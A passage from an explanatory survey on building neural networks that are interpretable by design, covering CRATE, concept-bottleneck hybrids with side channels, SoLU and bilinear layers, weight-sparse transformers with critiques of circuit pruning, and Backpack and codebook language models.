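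The cause is an approximation. R^c is a sum of terms of the form ½·log s, where each s is at least 1, so lowering the s values lowers R^c. Near s = 1, log s is approximately (s − 1) − (s − 1)²/2. At s = 1.5, the slopes of these two parts are 1 and −0.5, so the total slope is positive and a descent step lowers s. The attention step keeps only the second part, whose slope is negative, so descending on it raises s. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* includes the first part in its derivation, as a factor below 1 that shrinks Z before attention adds to it, but the layer as built omits this factor.

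Hu and colleagues then trained four versions to classify small photographs, from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections.

| Version | Attention step | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | As in the formula above | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| CRATE-N | Sign reversed, so that it lowers R^c | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| CRATE-T | Output matrix transposed | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| CRATE | Output matrix trained separately | 86.7% | 62.4% |

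Reversing the sign brought the network closer to its stated objective and made it more accurate, which is evidence that the objective captures something useful. But the two most accurate versions depart from the derivation, and nothing in it explains why a transposed matrix should help.

Whole networks did better on the objective than the attention step alone. Before training, with random weights, the first nine of twelve layers improved the objective almost steadily, and the last three made it worse. Training to classify images then worsened the objective at nearly every layer in all four versions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and that training restores information the task needs. If so, the objective explains the layers' form better than it describes what they do after training.

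They also found evidence in favour of the objective. Among networks of the same width, it predicted how much worse a network would do on new images than on its training images better than any of the 22 other measures they tried. Adding the objective to the training loss raised accuracy, though only from 86.67% to 86.79% for the full CRATE. All of these results come from small models on small images and may not hold for larger ones.

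*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) lists successors to CRATE, including the Token Statistics Transformer, whose attention takes time proportional to input length. The paper also derives its own network, which has no MLP-like layers. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents it as a natural question whether CRATE learns good features by optimising its objective.

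Even a positive answer would explain less than "fully interpretable" suggests. It would show that a certain layer gathers tokens into subspaces, but it would not show what any subspace represents. Training sets the directions U_k without labelling them, so anyone who wants to know why the network classified a photograph as a dog still has to analyse them, as with any other transformer. KalmanNet's gain and the ecologist's N1 get their meaning from the problem, whereas CRATE's objective describes good representations in general.

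### When there is no model to start from

Model-based design needs a usable description of the problem. Shlezinger and Eldar (2023), in *Model-Based Deep Learning*, restrict it to fields with "some level of reliable mathematical modelling". According to the 2021 chapter on communications, unrolling usually requires detailed knowledge, such as a full statistical model with at most a few parameters missing. Physics and engineering provide this knowledge for a scanner or a radio channel. Liu and Xu observed that image classification has no such theory, and neither does answering questions in plain language.

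A partly wrong model is more awkward than a missing one, because the design will usually still work. Suppose an engineer assumes that a sensor outputs x when it actually outputs 2x. Training can adjust the step size to compensate for the factor of two, and the network's answers will be right, but anyone who reads the trained value as a step size will be misled about both the algorithm and the sensor. Shlezinger and colleagues count such compensation as a strength of unrolling, and it does help accuracy. To keep the trained values interpretable as well, the designer has to fix the quantities that people can measure independently and represent the unknown remainder separately, as the ecologist did with N1.

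## What happens when a transparent part and an opaque part are combined?

The ecologist's equation is a hybrid, and she can interpret its opaque part because the equation gives that part's output a meaning. Most tasks have no such equation, and designers then connect the two parts in series or in parallel. In series, an opaque network computes features, and a readable model such as a decision tree turns them into an answer. In parallel, a readable path and an opaque path both contribute to the answer.

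### A readable head on opaque features

*Hybrid AI models* proposes a typical serial design, in which a neural network condenses the data into a list of numbers and a decision tree or logistic regression makes the final decision from those numbers. The paper reports accuracy comparable to deep learning on public data sets. Anyone can check the last step exactly, but a rule such as "feature 17 is above 0.4" doesn't help people who don't know what feature 17 measures.

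The weights of a linear head also mean little on their own. Suppose the network outputs the features 3 and 1, and the head gives them weights of 1 and 0, for a total of 3. Another network could output the sum and difference of these features, 4 and 2, and a head with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would again give 3. The two models agree on every input, even though the first head uses only one feature and the second weights two equally. In the extreme case, the network computes the answer itself and outputs it as a single feature. A decision tree on top of the network then needs only one split, which is easy to read but doesn't show how the network reached the answer.

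A serial hybrid is therefore only as understandable as its intermediate features. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, define an interpretable hybrid this way. One hybrid in their review diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. A convolutional network learns to tell whether a small block of a scan comes from a patient or a healthy person. Applied across a whole scan, it produces a map of probabilities, and a second network makes the diagnosis from that map. Both networks are opaque, but a doctor can see from the map where the first one found signs of disease. The map doesn't show what in the tissue raised the probability, or how much each region counted in the diagnosis. To address the second gap, some studies in the review also calculate how important each feature is to the second model.

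Munroe and colleagues count ProtoPNet, the network that compares birds with stored image patches, as a hybrid of this kind, and they describe a further problem with it. ProtoPNet finds a match in its coarse grid of vectors, then enlarges the grid to mark a region of the photograph. Wolf and colleagues proved that the marked region need not be the one that produced the match.

A serial design can also repair a model that gives unreliable answers. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) made copies of a handwritten digit, each redder than the last. They asked Moondream2, a model that answers questions about pictures, which of two copies was redder. It often chose wrongly, and some answers changed when the two pictures swapped places. The team then kept only the model's image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and added a simple rule that matches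 each picture to the nearest of several reference pictures, sorted by redness, and uses that reference's rank. The new ranking was right for every pair and needed no training. The encoder is still opaque, but anyone can check the order of the reference pictures. This was an easy case, with one measurable concept and one kind of picture.

Naming a model's features doesn't guarantee that its predictions depend on what the names mean. Label-free concept bottlenecks take their concept scores from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, instead of human labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests one by shuffling those matches, so that the names no longer fit the pictures. If the predictions depended on what the concepts mean, accuracy would fall to chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10's ten classes. The paper instead finds strong leakage, because the head can infer the class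 from the exact values of the scores.

### A side channel next to the concepts

In the parallel arrangement, the final step receives the named concepts c and a second input z, so y = f(c, z). An opaque network computes z directly from the image, and this path is called the side channel. The free neuron that Mahinpei and colleagues added to their bottleneck was a small side channel. Marton Havasi and colleagues developed the idea further in 2022.

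*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that a side channel can take several forms. It can be a list of unlabelled numbers, a single number added to the score, or a choice of which logical rule to apply to the concepts. The last form looks transparent because the user sees a rule about named properties, but the user can't tell why the network chose that rule over another. For example, if all five concepts are true for an image, the side channel might select the rule "yes if all five hold", even though "yes if the first holds" and "always yes", which ignores the concepts, would give the same answer.

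Designers accept these complications because predictions made only from concepts cannot contain more information about the answer than the concepts do. Let X be the input, C the concepts, Y the correct answer and Ŷ the best prediction that the readable head can make from C. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, as before. The second inequality holds because the model computes the concepts from the input, and no calculation can add information about Y that the input lacked. If four bird species are equally common and a photograph always identifies the species, the photograph holds 2 bits of information about it. If the only concept is "black wing", and two of the four species have one, the concept holds 1 bit. No head, however complex, can then name more than half of the birds correctly.

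The first inequality concerns the form of the head. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is true, and all four combinations are equally common. The concepts determine the answer, so they contain the full 1 bit of information about it. But the best-fitting weighted sum is 0.5 in all four cases, so it contains no information about the answer.

A side channel can make up for both losses. In the bird example, it can supply information missing from the concept list, such as beak shape. In the second case, Debot and Marra point out, it can supply "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and the head only has to add them. The side channel then contributes no new information, but it does the reasoning that the head was supposed to make visible. They observed this on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts are the identities of the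 digits. Models with linear heads were either very accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

### How joint training divides the credit

In *Introducing the Neuroexplicit Models Blog*, Lee (2025) lists interference between components as one drawback of hybrids and warns that it can make training unstable. Interference can also go unnoticed when training seems to go perfectly.

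Suppose a model recognises apples from one concept c, "round", and one side-channel feature t, which responds to texture. In every training picture, c and t both equal the answer y, which is 1 for an apple and 0 for anything else. The output is w_c·c + w_t·t, both weights start at zero, and training lowers the squared error. Since c and t are always equal, both weights receive the same correction at every step. They rise together until they add up to 1, at 0.5 each.

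The model now classifies every training picture correctly. Suppose it is then given a picture of a pear whose skin looks like an apple's. It wrongly scores the pear as round and outputs 1. When a user corrects c to 0, the output falls only to 0.5, half as far as it would if the model relied only on the concept. The size of this drop also depends on the side channel's scale. If the side channel encoded the same texture as 0 or 3 instead of 0 or 1, the weights would end at 0.1 and 0.3, and the correction would lower the output by only 0.1.

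Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss for making corrections work would not help here, because it relies on inserting true concept values, and c already has its true value in every training picture. The same loss can be very effective on real photographs. He trained an otherwise ordinary network on the bird task while overwriting 22 of its neurons with the true concept values, without any loss for predicting the concepts. The neurons still came to track the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81.

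### Isolation and consistency

Barbiero and colleagues approach the problem from a general theory. They set three requirements for a model to be interpretable to a particular user:

- The model's concepts must rank things in the same order as the user does.
- The output must depend only on those concepts.
- The model must combine them in a form the user can follow, such as a weighted sum.

The first requirement concerns order, not exact scores. In one test, the network that matched human scores most closely also reversed the most pairs.

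A designer can add each requirement to the loss as a penalty or build it into the architecture. Barbiero and colleagues compared these methods for the second requirement, in a small network with two inputs. A penalty applied at one point made the output follow the concept near that point, but not elsewhere. Building the requirement into the architecture made it hold for every input.

A side channel conflicts with the second requirement, so hybrids must meet two additional conditions. The first, isolation, requires that training the hybrid and then switching off the side channel give the same readable model as switching it off first and then training the rest. If S switches off the side channel and T applies any number of training steps, then S(T(f)) = T(S(f)) for a hybrid f.

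Take a hybrid that adds its two parts, f = F(c; θ) + r(x; φ), where F is the readable part and r the side channel. Isolation then requires two separate losses:

- L( F(c; θ), y ) trains the readable part.
- L( sg[F(c; θ)] + r(x; φ), y ) trains the side channel.

The stop-gradient operator sg passes on the value of F but blocks the gradient, so the side channel's loss cannot change θ. In the apple example, w_c now depends only on its own error, 1 − w_c for an apple, and rises to 1. The side channel's weight, w_t, depends on the remaining error, 1 − w_c − w_t. It rises at first, then falls back to zero as the concept accounts for more of the answer. If each step corrects a quarter of the relevant error, the weights change as follows.

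| Step | Joint training, w_c | Joint training, w_t | With stop-gradient, w_c | With stop-gradient, w_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Correcting the pear's roundness now lowers the output from 1 to 0, provided training has run long enough. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed post-hoc concept bottlenecks, which avoid the intermediate stage by fitting the readable part before the side channel.

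Isolation gives the concept all the credit that the two parts could share. The designer makes this choice, because the training pictures can't show whether roundness or texture is the better way to identify apples. If texture is better, the isolated model will still rely on roundness and make more mistakes on new pictures, but the user can see why.

The second condition, consistency, concerns corrections. Changing a concept from c to c′ must change the output of the whole model by exactly as much as it changes the output of the readable part:

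f(c′, x) − f(c, x) = F(c′) − F(c)

Isolation doesn't guarantee that correcting c changes the output by the amount its weight indicates. Suppose the side channel also receives c and computes t − c. In the readable part, c still has a weight of 1, but the total is c + (t − c) = t, so correcting c has no effect. If the side channel doesn't receive c and is only added to the readable part, correcting c has the effect its weight indicates.

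### Small language models with a side channel

Barbiero and colleagues tested the two conditions on five language models that they trained from scratch. One was an opaque baseline. The other four used 623 named concepts, extracted automatically from the text, and a linear layer from concepts to words. All five had a small four-layer transformer and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and were trained on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

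The team compared four designs. One had no side channel, and another had an unconstrained one. A third followed the Steerling design from Guide Labs, which encourages isolation and consistency through the loss. The last was the team's own, which builds in isolation and encourages consistency through the loss. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. They also changed concepts and measured how much the next-token probabilities moved.

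| Model | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 4.21 | Lowest | Not applicable |
| Concepts only | 4.92 | More than 10 times the opaque model's | Basis for comparison |
| Unconstrained side channel | 9.78 | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | About a third |
| Steerling design | 6.07 | Within a small factor of the opaque model's | Weakest of the four |
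| Isolated side channel | 6.02 | Lowest of the four concept models | About two thirds |

The unconstrained side channel took over most of the concepts' influence, much as in the apple example. Isolation preserved about twice as much of that influence, and the effect was the same with the side channel on or off. Switching on a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of the matching words in both the isolated model and the concepts-only model. The Steerling design is harder to compare because changing a concept there means adding a vector to the network's early layers. Suppressing a group of concepts this way brought the probability of its words close to zero.

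The isolated model also had lower perplexity than the Steerling design, which penalises the side channel for containing information about the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues think this penalty wastes capacity. An isolated side channel can reuse that information without affecting how the readable part learns.

The formula for isolation protects only the weights between concepts and words. The transformer that produces the concepts is trained together with the rest of the model, so the side channel's loss could still change the concepts. There was no sign of harm in these models, since the isolated model predicted its concepts slightly better than the concepts-only model.

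The paper's abstract says that such models "match" equivalent opaque ones, but the results section says only that a side channel closes most of the gap. The isolated model also had 43% more parameters than the opaque one. The models are very small and were trained on very simple text. The team presents the experiments as a demonstration of the theory, not an attempt at the best performance.

### How much has been explained?

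From these results, Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". This is right about some of the trade-off. To measure how much models depend on their side channels, Debot and Marra replaced z with a constant, such as its average, and scored each model by how often its predicted label stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on the digit task, where the concepts contain everything needed.

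They then added a penalty for any difference between predictions with and without the side channel. On the digit task, models with flexible heads became accurate without using the side channel. On photographs of celebrities, a model with a linear head reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Without the penalty, many of this model's largest weights for the label "young" belonged to unnamed features, whereas with it the largest belonged to concepts such as grey hair. Much of the reliance on side channels is therefore avoidable with little loss of accuracy.

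Better training can't remove the rest, because the inequality holds for every design. In the language models, using concepts alone gave more than ten times the perplexity of the opaque model, which means that the correct next token received, on average (a geometric mean), less than a tenth of the probability the opaque model gave it. The side channel made up most of that difference, and the list of concepts doesn't explain what the channel added.

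The theory's second requirement leads to the same conclusion. Barbiero and colleagues list it as built into their isolated model, but this can be true only of the readable part. The whole model can still predict different words for two texts with identical concept scores, and it has to do so to be more accurate than the concepts allow. The hybrid therefore contains an interpretable model and an accurate one, but they are not the same model. The trade-off remains in the share of each answer that comes from the side channel.

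Isolation doesn't make that share small. Debot and Marra tried a similar arrangement on the celebrity photographs, with one loss for the concept part alone and another to train the side channel. It raised their score only slightly.

The share is also hard to measure with a single number. Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score, which divides the information that the concepts hold about the answer by the information that the concepts and the input together hold about it. Debot and Marra object that this score can reach its maximum of 1 even when the model ignores the concepts. This happens if the input adds no information about the answer beyond the concepts, but a linear head gives the concepts zero weight and takes its answer from a single unnamed neuron.

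Their own score misses a different problem. In the jointly trained apple model, replacing t with its average of 0.5 gives outputs of 0.75 for apples and 0.25 for everything else. With a threshold of 0.5, no label changes, so the score is 100%, even though correcting c has only half the effect it should. The score is also less precise than they suggest. For a score of 60% on 1,000 test cases, they give a margin of 2 percentage points, but the formula they use gives about 4.

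When the outputs of the two parts are added together, a user can compare how much each part contributes to an answer. Suppose the concept "round" contributes 0.5 to the logit for "apple" and the side channel contributes nothing. Setting "round" to 0 then lowers the probability from 62% to 50%. If the side channel contributes 4, the same change lowers it from 98.9% to 98.2%. Both cases satisfy consistency exactly, because the logit falls by 0.5 each time, but in the second case the concept hardly affects the answer.

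## Can a transformer be trained so that its own weights are readable?

Hybrids need side channels because a list of named concepts is nearly always incomplete. Some designs use no list and instead constrain a transformer's layers or its training so that the units it learns are easier to analyse.

### An activation function that makes neurons compete

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the non-linear function in the MLPs. The usual choice, GeLU, is approximately x·sigmoid(1.7x) and treats every neuron separately. Their replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

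SoLU(x) = x·softmax(x)

The softmax shares add up to 1, so one strong neuron leaves little for the others. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, as (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through, while one spread over many neurons becomes much weaker, which should discourage superposition.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The team then followed it with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. This removed the loss in performance, even in a model with 50 billion parameters. In a blinded test, the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking for one rule that covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. They found one for about 60% of the neurons in SoLU models, against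 35% in ordinary ones. In the largest model the gain was much smaller, 42% against 33%.

Normalisation restored performance at least partly by reintroducing superposition. Suppose a feature produces the activations (1, −1, 1, −1) across four neurons. SoLU shrinks them to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). Their mean is 0.19 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so normalisation turns them back into (1, −1, 1, −1). The next layer receives the feature at full strength, but someone inspecting the neurons before normalisation sees only faint traces of it.

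Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to represent "left" and "right". After normalisation, much more of the text that weakly activated the neuron was unrelated to either word. They later became more pessimistic about their interpretability test, because a neuron's strongest activations don't show what it does the rest of the time.

### Layers that only multiply

SoLU makes neurons easier to label, but a non-linear function still separates an MLP's input weights from its output weights. Bilinear layers remove that function. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Lee Sharkey with proposing them for interpretability in 2023. Each layer computes two weighted sums per neuron and multiplies them:

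g(x) = (W·x) ⊙ (V·x)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The layer isn't linear, but it never combines more than two inputs at a time. Any output of the layer, or weighted sum of its outputs, therefore has the form xᵀQx, where Q is a table with one entry for each pair of inputs. Q comes directly from the weights, without any data, and standard linear algebra splits it into eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i:

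xᵀQx = Σ λ_i·(v_i·x)²

A single bilinear neuron computes the earlier example y = x1·x2 exactly, with W selecting x1 and V selecting x2. Its Q has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5, which give the same difference of two squares as in the Kolmogorov–Arnold example. Here the difference follows from the weights, without learned curves.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to images and text. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors for "5" responded to the digit's top stroke and lower part. The top eigenvectors of models from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so they depend much less on the random seed than many sparse autoencoder features do.

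In a small language model, the team found a circuit that reverses the expected sentiment after a negation. One feature becomes active when the current word is "not" or similar and the model favors a negative next word, such as "bad". The feature makes words such as "good" more likely. Q has large entries for pairs of a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature, but negligible entries for either alone, so the output feature needs both to become active. Two eigenvectors were enough to approximate its activity with a correlation of 0.66.

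Bilinear layers reach the same loss as standard gated layers in the same training time, and a marginally worse loss on the same amount of data. Choosing which output to explain is difficult. A digit classifier has ten obvious candidates, but inside a deep language model Pearce and colleagues had to use features from sparse autoencoders, so their analysis inherits the weaknesses of those features. The eigenvectors of Q are also always at right angles to one another, but the network's real features may not be.

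### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited each neuron to a few connections. They reasoned that this would make it harder to spread a concept over many neurons, because every part of the network that uses the concept would need a connection to each of those neurons.

They trained transformers much like GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Training still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if it becomes useful. They applied the same rule to the vectors that represent tokens. The only dense part is a table that scores each possible next token from the current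 one. A person can read this table directly, and because it covers common pairs of tokens, the sparse weights don't have to store them.

A milder rule keeps the largest quarter of the activations at each point and sets the rest to zero. The team also used a form of normalisation that doesn't subtract the average, so the zeros stay zero, unlike SoLU's small values, which normalisation could enlarge again.

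To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 tasks that each require choosing between two next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must remember whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream, and its edges are the non-zero weights between them.

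The search gives every node a switch and trains the switches to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. A node that is switched off stays fixed at its average activation over the training text. The team accepted a circuit once its loss reached 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right token.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. When the circuit for a task was removed and the rest of the network was left intact, performance on that task collapsed.

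For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better, since training could choose from more possible connections.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

The team studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

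In the first MLP, two neurons respond to the token that contains the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it shows where the string began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it shows which kind of mark was used. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query at the last token is constant, so it attends to the position with the large key, which is the opening mark, and copies the kind of mark from there. A positive value makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative value makes it use a single one.

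The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without knowing the task in advance. One of the circuit's nodes also kept its meaning on ordinary code, where it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. However, the team picked it as a particularly clean example.

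The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". After some manual tidying, it has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One attention channel detects open brackets. Its head attends about equally to every token so far, so the channel's output is the average of the detector over the text. A later head makes "]]" more likely if this average exceeds a threshold.

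Because the model uses an average in place of a count, the team predicted that it would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and the error followed the activation that stores the average. The team could also make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list.

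This is better evidence than a low task loss, because the circuit predicted how the whole network would behave on inputs that weren't used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. They may use the same averaging method, although long lists could be hard for small models for other reasons.

The bracket circuit is less self-contained than its size suggests, because its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The team had also removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task. The team only partly explains the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type.

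### The cost of sparse weights

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The chip can't make good use of these units when the non-zero weights are scattered through a matrix.

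Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses the same training method on models with 416 million parameters, but makes them much less sparse. Its sparsest models keep one weight in ten, or about 42 million.

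OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the approach "a very ambitious bet" and suggests reducing the compute it requires by either finding more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. The team has begun to try the second option with learned "bridges" between sparse and dense models.

Another approach keeps the weights dense but limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active at a time. The model's neurons scored 87% on a description test like the one Heap and colleagues ran on random networks. A dense model with the same loss scored 61%, and guessing would score 50%.

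The dense model reached that loss with an eighth as many neurons, so this kind of readability requires a wider model. The constraint also doesn't make the attention heads easier to read. Random networks can do well on such tests too, so the comparison shows only that the neurons are easier to describe, which may be partly because they respond to simpler things.

The sparse neurons are also useful for testing methods of analysis, because the correct answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving both the right number of features and the right number of active ones. They compared the vectors that the model's neurons write with the closest features each method found. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder. Even in these favourable conditions, the transcoder recovered the model's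 real units only approximately.

### Circuits that exist only after pruning

In 2026, a researcher on an Anthropic fellowship repeated the weight-sparse experiments with simple English stories. The main result held up fairly well. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks, and some did on the third. But several checks suggested the circuits did not show how the models worked.

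One check on pruning used a task that the model had no reason to be able to do. In the normal task, the model completes a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. That circuit can't describe anything the model was doing, though it was at least larger than the circuit for the normal task, which needed only about 10 nodes.

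Such a circuit can arise because removing nodes changes the computation. Suppose one node raises the logit of "is" by 2 after a male name, and another lowers it by 2. In the full model they cancel out, so male names have no effect on "is". If pruning deletes only the second node, the remaining circuit raises the logit of "is" after a male name. A large network has many nodes, and the search can delete any combination that gives the wanted answer.

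Individual nodes also changed their meaning. One responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to the name instead attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded only to names, so the head's attention to other words made no difference.

The most serious failure involved sentences with two people, where the last word had to be "him" or "her" to match the first person. In every example used for pruning, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second person alone. Of 100 runs of the search, 77 reached the target loss,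 but many of the resulting circuits got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong.

Normalisation was again part of the problem. Deleting nodes makes the activations smaller, and the final normalisation enlarges what remains, which can make a few weak contributions look decisive. When the researcher held the normalisation factors at their values from the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

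The researcher concluded that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are only weak evidence about sparse training itself. The results also apply only partly to OpenAI's circuits, because Gao and colleagues set deleted nodes to their average value, while the researcher set them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher suspects that using averages gives more faithful circuits, although the circuit for the pronoun task would then need about 100 nodes.

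Gao and colleagues had already reported that their circuits fail a stricter test. If a node is irrelevant to a task, giving it any value it takes on other text should not affect the result. This was much harder to achieve than keeping the result unchanged with the node fixed at its average. The criticism affects the bracket circuit least, since that circuit correctly predicted errors of the full model. The 16-fold difference in size is more doubtful because it depends entirely on pruning, and a more faithful method could increase or reduce it.

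### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when single MLP weights matter, across all the kinds of text the model was trained on. They did not use pruning.

The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. Given those places, a language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each expressing a possible rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then removed it only where the rule applied. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If keeping it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 1, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If removing it only where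 the rule applies raises the loss by 9, the other places account for 10%. The score is the lower of the first percentage and 100% minus the second, which is 90% here.

A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 75% and applied to no more than half of all positions. The strictest version of the test required a reliably high average score over ten new text samples.

| Model | Same text the rule came from | One new sample | Ten new samples, strict test |
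|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model (simple stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model (simple stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover non-zero weights only. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which correspond to the middle column. The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Under the strict test, sparsity raised the share of interpretable weights about sixfold. The percentages are less certain because they varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

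This supports sparse training without relying on pruned circuits, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights still failed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation. But if 99% of a model's weights are zero, that would be true even if nobody understood any of the non-zero weights.

A neuron's individual weights can reveal more than a label for the whole neuron. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers. Of its nine input weights, some respond to one-digit numbers and others to two-digit or three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron that seemed to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered", also had weights that lowered its activity for verbs of thought, such as "believed".

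Such a rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it does then. The rules also cover only nearby words, so they miss weights that depend on meaning or on distant text. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When the rule could also use the eight preceding tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

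## Can a large language model be made to work through named concepts?

Rules about when a single weight matters don't describe a text in the terms people use, such as topic or tone. A concept bottleneck does use such terms, but the one Koh and colleagues built for birds needed only 112 concepts to choose among 200 species. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens on any subject, and no ready-made list of concepts covers that range. Early designs therefore did without named concepts or were limited to narrow tasks.

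### Word senses, codes and adversarial training

In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), Hewitt and colleagues gave every word in the vocabulary several fixed vectors, called sense vectors. The model's representation at position i is a weighted sum of the senses of the words in the text:

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij·C(x_j)_ℓ

C(x_j)_ℓ is sense ℓ of the word at position j, and the weights α are never negative. Multiplying o_i by the output matrix gives the logits, so each sense adds its own fixed list of token scores, scaled by its weight. If one sense of "bank" adds 2 to the logit of "loan" at a weight of 1, it adds 1 at a weight of 0.5, and no context can make it lower that logit. A reader can therefore study each sense once, without reference to any particular input. But a separate, opaque network computes the weights from the whole context. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023)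 applies the same formula to Chinese characters.

Tamkin and colleagues (*Codebook Features*, 2023) replaced a network's hidden states with sums of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned codebook. They fine-tuned two language models this way, with 21 million and 410 million parameters, and both still predicted text well. The codes were better than single neurons at detecting simple patterns, such as four-digit numbers starting with 2. People still have to work out what each code means, as with a sparse autoencoder, but the model computes with the codes themselves rather than with hidden states that the codes only approximate. Gao and colleagues point out in their survey of transparent language models that the results cover only fairly small models and a few tasks.

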